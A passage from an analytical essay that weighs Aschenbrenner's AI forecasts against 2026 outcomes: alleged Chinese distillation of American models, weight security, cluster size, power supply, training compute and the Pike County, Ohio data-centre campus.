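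The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed accusation on 8 September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six companies of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, often through intermediaries that hid who was querying the models.

| Company | Alleged period | What it allegedly copied |
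|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Reasoning, writing and specialised skills, for its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Software engineering and mathematics, with Claude Fable 5 data used for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service dialogue and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning and software engineering, for its M2 model |
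| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding and work as an agent, for its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data, and data from Claude Opus |

The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that the agencies alleged only likely awareness, not direction. On the agencies' account, the companies did the copying, and Beijing probably knew about it and did not stop it.

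Some details of the advisory are odd. The agencies list models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 that January, so those two models could have helped with later updates but not with the original version. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released publicly. These details don't refute the accusation, but they are a reason not to treat distillation as the whole explanation for R1.

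None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied in general terms, telling the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations" and saying that China's progress in AI came from its own strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce had earlier rejected the charge against Moonshot and added that distillation was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The claim about distillation is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

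American companies are also divided. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter with Meta, Microsoft and others, calling distillation an essential technique and asking policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorised data collection. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind, and Meta has released a model that it says it trained partly by distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI, which pressed for the investigation, compete with the cheaper Chinese models. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that the American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

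### Why locking up the weights does not stop it

Distillation copies a model's behaviour from its outputs, which a company selling access to the model has to show its customers. The copying requires little text. A billion tokens, or about 750 million words, takes up roughly 4.4 gigabytes, about 0.2 per cent of the size of a 2-terabyte weights file. A company with millions of customers normally sends out far more than that, so a limit on outgoing data would not prevent distillation.

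The company has to look for suspicious customers instead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press (2026) that separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". He thought that sharing information between laboratories would help, and that the government could coordinate it. The agencies also recommended sharing information. By doing so, developers and cloud companies may detect a campaign that any one developer would see only as a few odd accounts.

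They also advised companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is worth less. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would give an innocent customer worse answers with no way of knowing it. This would be serious for someone relying on the model for medical or engineering work.

A laboratory could stop outsiders from distilling its best model by keeping it for internal use, as the SL5 draft envisages for an automated researcher. Aschenbrenner's worst case, in which an automated researcher is stolen just before an intelligence explosion, therefore depends mainly on the theft of weights and research secrets. Distillation matters more for the gap between products on the market.

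The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers make a lasting gain from each generation of American models they distil, just as AI systems are starting to speed up AI research. Kratsios had made the commercial complaint in an April memo, writing that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The match may be only apparent, because a distilled model may do well on tests that resemble its training data and worse on unfamiliar work.

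In June the White House ordered agencies to form partnerships with AI companies to counter distillation. This fairly small role for government fits the problem. Taking over the laboratories would not help, because a model could be distilled in the same way if a state-owned company sold access to it.

### No confirmed theft of model weights

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of a frontier model's weights being stolen as of December 2025, and none had come to light by early December 2026. In the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies said either that the intruders had not reached the weights or that there was no sign they had.

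One explanation is that the protections work, helped by the size of the files. Another, which fits Aschenbrenner's expectations, is that the most capable intelligence services haven't yet made stealing weights a top priority. A state may also have stolen weights without anyone else knowing. A thief who ran the model only on its own computers would leave few signs, and a laboratory that discovered the loss might keep it to itself, as OpenAI did with the 2023 intrusion.

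The distillation campaigns are weak evidence against the last explanation. A company that had Claude's weights would have little reason to open thousands of fraudulent accounts to query the model, so the accused companies probably did not have the weights of the models they were copying. This is weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence, which might keep a stolen model for its own use.

In its December 2026 statement on working with the laboratories, the NSA said that foreign intelligence services were actively targeting the companies' models, research and people. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) describes how the agency was also responding that month to reports that it had asked laboratories to pause some research on encryption. The NSA is better placed than almost anyone to know about foreign targeting, but its statement was about attempts and gave no examples, and the agency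 has an interest in showing that the laboratories need its help.

"Easily penetrated" fairly describes some parts of these companies. Outsiders have reached their messages, accounts, business software and some code, and an employee took thousands of pages. Nobody has shown publicly that the systems storing their weights are as easy to penetrate. The tests by Cathedral and Hacktron can't settle this, because a start-up that wants to publish its results stops early and stays within the law, while a state can spend years on an attack and recruit insiders. The tests' success does give a rough idea of the least a state could do.

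The public knows so little about these incidents partly because companies can often decide what to disclose. If they had to report serious intrusions confidentially to the FBI or CISA, the government could compare cases across laboratories and judge whether a state was behind them. Under such a rule, OpenAI's executives could not have chosen whether to report the 2023 intrusion.

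## The trillion-dollar cluster: forecast and outcome

Aschenbrenner argued for a government project partly because of espionage and partly because he expected frontier AI to need an industrial build-up so large that private companies might not manage the last stages alone. He gave numbers and dates for this build-up, and the first of those dates have arrived.

### What Aschenbrenner forecast

The computing power used to train leading models had been growing about tenfold every two years. Aschenbrenner asked how large the biggest training cluster would become if this growth continued.

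| Year | Largest training cluster (H100-equivalents) | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 (for GPT-4) | $500 million | 10 megawatts | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 megawatts | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | The Hoover Dam |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | A small or medium American state |
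| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | More than 20% of American electricity production |

A second table covers global AI investment. He expected this to double every year and the largest cluster to grow faster, because he thought the biggest projects would take a growing share of the chips. TSMC, in the last column, is the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

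| Year | World AI investment | AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | Power, as a share of American electricity production | Share of TSMC's 2024 advanced production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | Tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | About 100 million | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | Hundreds of millions | 100% | 400% |

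He used American electricity only as a yardstick, since some of the data centres would be in other countries.

### Would there be enough gas?

Aschenbrenner thought power would be the tightest limit and natural gas the quickest source of it. The shale fields around Pennsylvania were producing about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day. By his figures, that could run just under 150 gigawatts of ordinary generators, or 250 gigawatts of combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's waste heat to drive a second turbine. A new well produces about 10 million cubic feet a day, and he concluded that about 1,200 new wells would supply the 100-gigawatt cluster.

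The 1,200 wells would fall somewhat short of powering a 100-gigawatt cluster. They would produce 12 billion cubic feet of gas a day, a third of the region's output. The full output could generate 250 gigawatts, so a third would generate about 83. Reaching 100 gigawatts would take around 1,440 wells with combined-cycle plants and at least 2,400 with ordinary generators. He assumed 40 drilling rigs that each complete three wells a month. At that rate, drilling would take 12 months for combined-cycle plants or at least 20 for ordinary generators, instead of ten.

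He made a bigger mistake about sustaining the gas supply. New wells have to replace old ones as they run down, and he thought two a month, the work of a single rig, would be enough. But he also estimated that a well yields about 20 billion cubic feet over its life, which the cluster would burn in less than a day and a half. It would need about 22 new wells a month, which would keep seven or eight rigs busy.

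Neither mistake changes his conclusion that the country has enough gas. The region had about 80 rigs at work as recently as 2019, so it could add the 40 for the initial drilling and keep eight of them afterwards.

Turbines are a more serious problem than gas supply. Aschenbrenner recognised that they would be harder to get, but thought companies could build combined-cycle plants in about two years, for roughly $100 billion per 100 gigawatts. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, waits for the largest turbines have since reached six years, and manufacturers have sold everything they can make through 2027. A company that joined a six-year queue in late 2026 would get its turbine in 2032. Smaller turbines arrive sooner but burn more gas for the same electricity.

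Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas plants that developers plan to build for data centres' own use. Together, these plants could easily power the 2030 cluster, but developers are unlikely to finish them all this decade because of the queue for turbines.

Aschenbrenner called the obstacles to building in America "entirely self-made" and blamed climate commitments and slow permits. A government can speed up permits and offer land, but deregulation would do little to shorten a six-year queue.

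### The 2026 forecasts against the record

Most of the data for 2026 come from Epoch AI. In September it ranked Colossus 2, in Memphis, first by power among operating data centres. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page updated in late November, estimates the site's computing power, and *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) gives Epoch AI's cost estimate for the wider Memphis campus. The best starting point for world chip numbers is *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), which reports Epoch AI's figures for July. The spending figure comes from Stock Alarm, a market-alert service, and is the least certain.

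| Forecast for 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Largest cluster has 1 million H100-equivalents | 1,475,000 at Colossus 2 in November |
| It draws 1 gigawatt | 946 megawatts in September, for the computers alone |
| It costs tens of billions of dollars | $48.7 billion for the whole Memphis campus |
| World AI investment reaches $500 billion | Over $600 billion of capital spending by the big cloud companies |
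| Companies ship tens of millions of H100-equivalents | Roughly 27 million in the year to July |
| AI's power equals 5% of American electricity production | About 6% by the end of 2025, if data centres ran at full capacity |

These are good results for rough calculations made two years earlier. The site has also kept growing. In early December, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns it, said Colossus 2 would roughly double from 1,246 megawatts within about 30 days (Winer, 2026, *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*). By Winer's count, it would then have more computing power than all known AI sites in the European Union combined. Musk's figure may include cooling and other equipment that Epoch AI leaves out.

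Aschenbrenner's forecast for the largest cluster came true only in part, because he meant a cluster that trains one model. Epoch AI lists four users of Colossus 2: Anthropic, the coding company Cursor, the AI developer Reflection, and SpaceXAI, which owns the chips. The largest training run there may therefore use far fewer than a million H100-equivalents. Sharing also complicates security, since a laboratory that rents chips from a competitor has to protect its model from that competitor as well as from spies.

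The spending figure includes cloud companies' spending on buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, but it leaves out Chinese companies, SpaceXAI and many smaller investors. Global AI investment was probably near or above $500 billion.

The shipment figure is an estimate based on two other figures. Liang reports that more than 60 large sites have about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 44 million. According to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at this rate, the most recent year would account for 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold, or about 27 million H100-equivalents.

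Aschenbrenner also worried that slow permits at home might push American companies to build clusters in the Middle East, where a host government could seize the site or someone with physical access to the machines could steal the weights. He was much less worried about chip factories abroad. He compared them to foreign uranium deposits, and an AGI data centre abroad to storing nuclear weapons there. So far companies have mostly built in the United States, which dominates Epoch AI's list of the largest sites. China has three sites on the list.

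### Who paid, and the fall in AI shares

Companies and their investors paid for the 2026 build-up. Usually one company buys the chips and a laboratory rents them, as at Colossus 2. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. The laboratories pay with revenue from customers and money from investors, so the chip owners depend on both continuing.

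Aschenbrenner thought AI revenue would grow quickly enough to support much larger investments. His example was Microsoft Office, which had about 350 million paid subscribers. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI assistant, Microsoft would earn about $140 billion a year from it. He expected a company with AI revenue on that scale to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the next round.

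In August, construction and investment were still speeding up despite local opposition and shortages of power and workers, according to Vincent (2026) in *Reports*. Investors became more doubtful in the autumn. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 per cent to about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), Reuters reported investors' worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction.

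The fall in share prices came too late to affect the 2026 forecasts. It matters more for 2028, when Aschenbrenner expected investment of $2 trillion, more than three times what the big cloud companies are spending now. To spend that much, companies would probably have to borrow much more and sell many more new shares. If a company's share price falls by a quarter, it has to sell a third more shares to raise the same amount, and lenders who doubt the returns will charge more interest.

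A few bad weeks on the stock market don't show that companies have cut their plans. But one of Aschenbrenner's precedents for AI investment ended in a crash. Telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's money between 1996 and 2001, and the crash bankrupted several of them. The cables they laid proved useful later, but AI chips lose their value much faster, so a long pause in investment would leave less of use behind.

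The running costs of the later clusters roughly indicate the revenue they would need. Epoch AI estimated that one gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year to run, so a 10-gigawatt cluster would cost $85 billion a year, a little over twice what Anthropic now spends on all its computing. Anthropic's spending would reach that level in about seven months if it kept growing fourfold a year. A 100-gigawatt cluster would cost $850 billion a year, which one company probably could not pay unless AI had already taken over much of the world's paid work. Aschenbrenner expected AI to do something like this, but also thought the 2030 cluster might require "a national consortium".

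The largest sites have also been growing more slowly than he assumed. Epoch AI's doubling time of ten months means growth of about 2.3 times a year, compared with his 3.2. From 946 megawatts in September 2026, this trend reaches 10 gigawatts in mid-2029 and 100 gigawatts in the spring of 2032. If Colossus 2 does double in January, it would instead reach 10 gigawatts in late 2028 on the same trend, in time for his forecast. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so a site could have 10 million H100-equivalents before it draws 10 gigawatts.

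Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* reported in November that companies were planning sites far bigger than today's largest, even as opposition to them surged.

### How much computing one model takes

Whether frontier AI development requires such clusters is a separate question. Aschenbrenner thought a $100 billion cluster, or a smaller one, would probably be enough for AGI, and that a trillion-dollar cluster might be for superintelligence.

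The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

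A cluster of the size that Aschenbrenner forecast for 2026 could do this very quickly. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at most, and in a large training run it might manage 40 per cent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The calculation is then:

1. One chip performs 0.4 × 10¹⁵, or 4 × 10¹⁴, operations a second.
2. A million chips perform 4 × 10²⁰ a second.
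3. Dividing 10²⁶ by 4 × 10²⁰ gives 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

A real run would take longer, because many training steps must happen one after another, which limits how much time extra chips can save, and because reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently. A developer would also more likely use fewer chips. About 32,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, drawing about 32 megawatts at Aschenbrenner's rate of one kilowatt per chip. His forecast cluster for 2024 was already three times that size.

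His trend also implied much larger training runs. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a hundredfold increase by 2026 would mean 2 × 10²⁷, at least 20 times what most of that year's Claude models used. Companies built a site of the size he forecast, but Anthropic produced some of the world's best models without a training run as large as his trend implied.

Anthropic's statement covers only most of the models, and the exceptions may include the most capable. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, suggests that the larger Claude Fable and Mythos models used more, and considers a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Fable 5. The same commenter guesses that the next, larger model, which Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. This would take six weeks on the million-chip cluster. If the guess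 is right, Anthropic will reach Aschenbrenner's training trend about a year late.

Other laboratories may need more computing power than Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). xAI used roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents for Grok 4, about three times as many chips as in the 32,000-chip cluster described above.

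### Why the laboratories still want more chips

Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, even though training a typical model takes only a small part of it. Much of the rest goes to serving customers and running experiments. On the figures above, a million H100s could train more than 120 such models in a year.

Serving customers takes a great deal of computing because every answer uses some. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations per token for each weight it uses. The commenter on LessWrong guesses that some recent Claude models use about 450 billion weights at a time. Such a model would perform 10²⁶ operations to produce about 110 trillion tokens, or roughly a million tokens for each of 100 million users. A programmer running several AI agents could use a million tokens in a day. Aschenbrenner expected serving to take a strong majority of all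 AI chips, and noted that Meta had only about 45,000 of its planned 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters.

Experiments matter more for the frontier itself. Researchers think of many possible improvements and can only find out which ones work by training models with them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of progress is proportional to

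(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

Doubling computing alone speeds up progress by 37 per cent, while doubling both computing and the number of researchers makes it twice as fast. If AI systems did the work of ten times as many researchers but the laboratory had no more chips, progress would be only about 3.5 times faster. Automated researchers would therefore give a laboratory a strong reason to buy more chips. The exponents behind these figures are assumptions, but the basic point doesn't depend on them, because ideas are not worth much if nobody can test them.

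Tadepalli uses this to reinterpret an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have bought more chips to keep up with its AI-assisted researchers, and that AI's own share falls below half once the extra chips are counted.

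Anthropic reported that AI-driven research used about 12 per cent of its research computing in the week of 13 to 20 July and safety work used about 6 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. One week is a small sample, but people evidently still directed the work that used most of the research computing.

Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the progress but still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. These views are compatible because laboratories use computing power to find better algorithms, and some algorithms are only useful on a large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect of scale with invented numbers. A new network design might improve efficiency by only 10 per cent in a small training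 run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A developer with few chips might test the design, see little benefit and drop it.

Small experiments are still informative, though they may underestimate such gains. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and covered only pre-training.

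Post-training can also make a model more capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. The two companies measure prediction on different texts, so comparisons between them are rough, but these comparisons are within each company. They suggest that a laboratory with good post-training methods and enough computing to try them can get a much better model out of the same pre-training.

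### What open-weight models add

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a few months behind the best closed models. If only the owners of gigantic clusters could build frontier models, the gap should be much larger, because most of the good open-weight developers are Chinese and American export controls limit the chips they can buy. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months on a general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a larger gap in hacking skills.

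A company can therefore get close to the frontier without the world's largest data centre. Huge data centres also don't guarantee a place there. Amazon is one of the world's biggest builders of data centres, but Raschka put its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind.

The small gap is weaker evidence of what it takes to lead. A follower can draw on published research and distillation, so it needs fewer experiments than the laboratory that discovered an approach. The comparison also leaves out models that leading laboratories use only internally. A developer that publishes its weights can leave much of the work of serving users to others, who need their own chips.

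These findings create a problem for governments that want to control AI by watching large clusters. backslashN calls them bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because a secret project might need fewer chips than the negotiators assumed. McCandlish said a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. Hiding 32,000 chips would be harder than hiding a stolen file but far easier than hiding a gigawatt site.

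Smaller training runs are easier to secure. The SL5 draft's single-facility rule for enclaves would be very hard to meet if training one model needed a gigawatt, but a run that needs about 32 megawatts could fit in one fairly ordinary data centre building with shielding around it. However, a laboratory's automated researchers would also run their experiments inside the protected network, so the laboratory could still need a huge secure site for the research that leads to its next model.

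## The Portsmouth campus and federal help with land and power

OpenAI has agreed to rent most of a campus that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, plans to build in Pike County, Ohio. The campus would draw about ten times as much electricity as the largest AI data centre running in 2026. The Trump administration launched the project on federal land and promised it money from a trade deal, so the project illustrates what a government can add to a build-out that companies mostly pay for themselves.

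The land is the site of the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, which enriched uranium until 2001. The Energy Department still owns the land and is cleaning up radioactive and other contamination. According to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*, the site was one of 16 federal sites the department listed in 2025 as places where technology companies might build.

### What the government announced

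The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), dated 20 March, confirms the figures in news reports. It describes 10 gigawatts of data centres and 10 gigawatts of new generation, and 9.2 gigawatts of that generation would burn natural gas. Japan would provide $33.3 billion for the gas plants, out of $550 billion it had promised to invest in the United States under a trade deal. SB Energy would spend $4.2 billion on transmission with AEP Ohio, the local electricity utility. In a fact sheet published the same day, the Department of Energy (2026) added that it was leasing land to a company affiliated with SB Energy, which would pay to speed up the clean-up.

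The gas plants would cost $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts, or about $3.6 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the plants for Aschenbrenner's 100-gigawatt cluster would cost about $360 billion. That is more than the $100 billion he assumed but still much less than the cost of the chips.

OpenAI announced its 20-year lease in August. Forster (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* that the lease covers about 8 gigawatts, which SB Energy will build, own and operate. That figure is for the computing equipment alone, and cooling and other losses bring the total to about 10 gigawatts. The lease covers 17 buildings of 472 megawatts each, so two of them together would match today's largest site.

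### Progress by late November 2026

Most of the campus is now planned for private land rather than the federal site. In May SB Energy applied to Ohio's environmental regulator for permission to build on 1,016 acres of private land, mostly farmland (Forster, 2026, *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*). The company said it would use both sites but had not decided how to divide the campus between them. SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, a notice to the federal council that coordinates permits, puts the private area at about 2,700 acres. By October the company was telling investors that it expected to put a substantial majority of the buildings on private land, according to the company's filing with the financial regulator (Salley, 2026, *Beyond the PORTS Fence*).

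Construction has barely begun. *Route 23, Ohio*, an investment commentary (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), describes satellite images from late October and early November that show cleared land near the first two buildings but no foundations. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the rest by 2032.

The gas plants are less certain than the March announcement suggested. SB Energy's permit notice says the Commerce Department has already awarded the money for them. But its investor filing, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, says the plants are "expected to be funded" and that SB Energy has no agreement, binding or otherwise, with any government body on funding, building, owning or running them. An amendment of 19 November still described them as "not yet financed or constructed". Eight months after the announcement, the $33.3 billion was still only a promise, though the governments may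 yet pay it and companies have legal reasons to be cautious in what they tell investors.

The data centres themselves depend on private money, and SB Energy has little of its own. According to SiliconANGLE, it lost $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026 on sales of $139 million, almost none of which came from data centres. It planned to sell shares to the public, but The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that it might put this off until 2027. Nvidia has done more than any government to help the project get financing. It has paid $1.5 billion in advance for SB Energy shares, and it will guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's obligations as tenant, about three times the promised Japanese funding, in case OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying.

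### Why power takes years

A large data centre in this part of the country usually has to get through four stages before it can run at full power:

1. **Grid connection.** The developer asks the local utility for a supply. The utility and PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and a dozen other states, simulate the network to see whether it could carry the extra load on a bad day, such as a heatwave with one major line out of service.
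2. **Transmission.** If the network couldn't cope, the utility has to build lines and substations. It needs a route, rights over the land and, in Ohio, a state certificate.
3. **Generation.** If the region has too little spare electricity, somebody has to build power plants. A gas plant needs turbines, a pipeline, an air pollution permit and its own state certificate. If it will sell power to the grid, PJM has to study its connection too.
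4. **Site permits.** Anyone who wants to fill streams or wetlands needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which brings a federal environmental review and checks on protected species. In Pike County these include bats.

Developers can work on several stages at once, so the slowest one determines when they finish, and they can avoid some stages altogether. On 19 November the Ohio Power Siting Board approved gas plants in two other counties that will each supply a neighbouring data centre without a grid connection, according to Pickerington Online's *OPSB Approves Natural Gas Power Plant in Millersport* (2026). One has 1,350 megawatts of gas generation and 1,040 megawatts of batteries. These developers don't have to wait for PJM or new lines, but they still need turbines and gas, and they can't draw on the grid if a plant fails.

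Federal land and federal authority help much more with some of these obstacles than with others.

| Obstacle | What federal land or authority can do | Position in Pike County |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | An old industrial site may have strong lines, and a federal regulator oversees PJM's rules | The existing grid should supply most of the first 800 megawatts |
| Transmission lines | Fairly little, because states approve most routes | AEP filed a settlement on 3 November, but it depends partly on a PJM study |
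| Turbines | Federal land makes no difference | SB Energy says it has access to reservations that meet its schedule |
| Gas pipeline | A federal regulator can approve an interstate pipeline over local objections | No application by 12 November |
| Power plant certificate | State authority still applies | A 1.77-gigawatt plant is under review, and a 5-gigawatt plant has not formally applied |
| Wetlands and wildlife | Federal agencies decide, and the White House can press them to hurry | SB Energy applied to the Army Corps in May |

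An official told New Project Media that there was a consensus that using federal land would not let the developer avoid the state's review of its power plants (*Details emerge on CPV, SB Energy plants in Ohio*). The state board planned hearings on the first plant for 10 December and 6 January.

It is hard to tell from outside whether SB Energy has reserved enough turbines. In November SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge to pull back from reservations for power equipment, according to Cape Fear Advisors, yet SB Energy kept telling investors that it had the turbine reservations it needed. Because buyers must queue for large turbines, a gap in those reservations could delay the later buildings more than any permit could.

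SB Energy drew up a layout with clusters of smaller buildings that would have avoided streams and wetlands, but it chose a different one, which made the wetlands problem harder to solve. The Army Corps' quick general permit for commercial building covers the loss of no more than half an acre of wetland. The complex would take in nearly 14 acres of wetland, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026), and SB Energy expects to need the slower individual permit.

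The site's main advantage may be its old electricity supply. SB Energy attributes the spare capacity on nearby transmission lines partly to the closure of the uranium plant, which used a great deal of power. A data centre on a neighbouring farm can use the same lines, so the government's ownership of the land matters less than its decision in the 1950s to put a large electricity user there.

### What Anthropic asked for and what the government did

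Anthropic's July 2025 report, *Build AI in America*, set out the laboratories' case for federal help. It estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of power by 2028, and that training a single frontier model would need a 5-gigawatt data centre that year. Two days after the report's release, the administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, and President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres. The government must have drafted both before the report came out, so their overlap with it reflects agreement more than influence, although Anthropic had made similar requests in March.

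| What Anthropic wanted | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Federal land for data centres | Told the Energy, Interior and Defense departments to offer suitable sites |
| Faster environmental reviews | Ordered new exemptions for some projects and opened a coordinated permit process to large data centres |
| Faster grid connections | In October 2025, asked the federal energy regulator to consider national rules for users above 20 megawatts |
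| More long-distance transmission | Promised a better grid, but left most decisions on routes with the states |
| More turbines and transformers | Allowed loans, guarantees and grants for data-centre projects, with no comparable programme for equipment factories |

The government has done the most on land and federal permits, where it could act by itself because it owns the land and employs the officials who issue the permits. It has done less about transmission, where it would have to override the states, and about turbines, where it would have to persuade manufacturers to build factories for a boom that might not last.

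Under a later measure, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of 2026, developers that sign promise to bring or buy new power for their data centres and to pay for the grid upgrades those centres need. Anthropic's report had treated power mainly as a matter of national competition, but by 2026 the administration also had to persuade voters that they wouldn't pay for the data centres' power.

The Portsmouth project has been only a limited test of the federal package. SB Energy asked the permitting council for help with one Army Corps permit and told the council it needed no permitting help from the Energy Department. The company did not expect federal financing for the data centres.

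### The comparison with China

*Build AI in America* also pointed out, as American companies and officials often do, that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added only several dozen. Both figures are right. The Chinese government reported about 430 gigawatts, and the US Energy Information Administration counted just under 50.

However, capacity is a poor measure of available electricity. About 280 of China's 430 gigawatts were solar panels, which average around a seventh of their maximum output over a year, and about 10 of the American gigawatts were batteries, which generate no electricity. Growth in electricity used or generated is a better measure. China's consumption rose by about 630 terawatt-hours in 2024, equal to a constant 72 gigawatts, while American generation rose by about 125 terawatt-hours, or 14 gigawatts. By this measure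 China's lead is about five to one, compared with nine to one by capacity. China's growth that year could have run seven campuses like the one in Ohio, and America's could have run one.

The gap is still large, but it doesn't show that the United States can't power its AI industry. American demand for electricity hardly grew for about 15 years, so utilities had little reason to add capacity. Most of China's new electricity goes to factories, homes and vehicles. The United States also has far more AI chips than China, and a country needs chips to use spare electricity for AI.

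The comparison does support the weaker claim that if China gets enough chips, it will probably find it easier to power them than the United States would, as Aschenbrenner also thought. China's state-owned grid companies can plan lines and power stations together, while a developer in Ohio has to coordinate a utility, a regional grid operator, several regulators and a gas pipeline. This is a good argument for fixing American permitting and transmission, but not for having the government run the laboratories.

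### Bills, water, air and the vote in Ashville

The clearest recent protest in Ohio came from the village of Ashville, where 81 per cent of voters rejected a planned data-centre complex. Weeks later the state siting board approved an 800-megawatt gas plant to supply it, according to The Columbus Focal's *Ohio Regulators Approve 800-Megawatt Gas Plant for Ashville Data Center* (2026). The board has authority over the power plant but not the data centre. Critics pointed out that Ohio has blocked renewable energy projects over local objections, Canary Media's *Ohio OKs gas plant for data centers despite local voter backlash* reported. If local opposition is a good reason to refuse a solar farm, it seems an equally good reason to refuse a gas plant.

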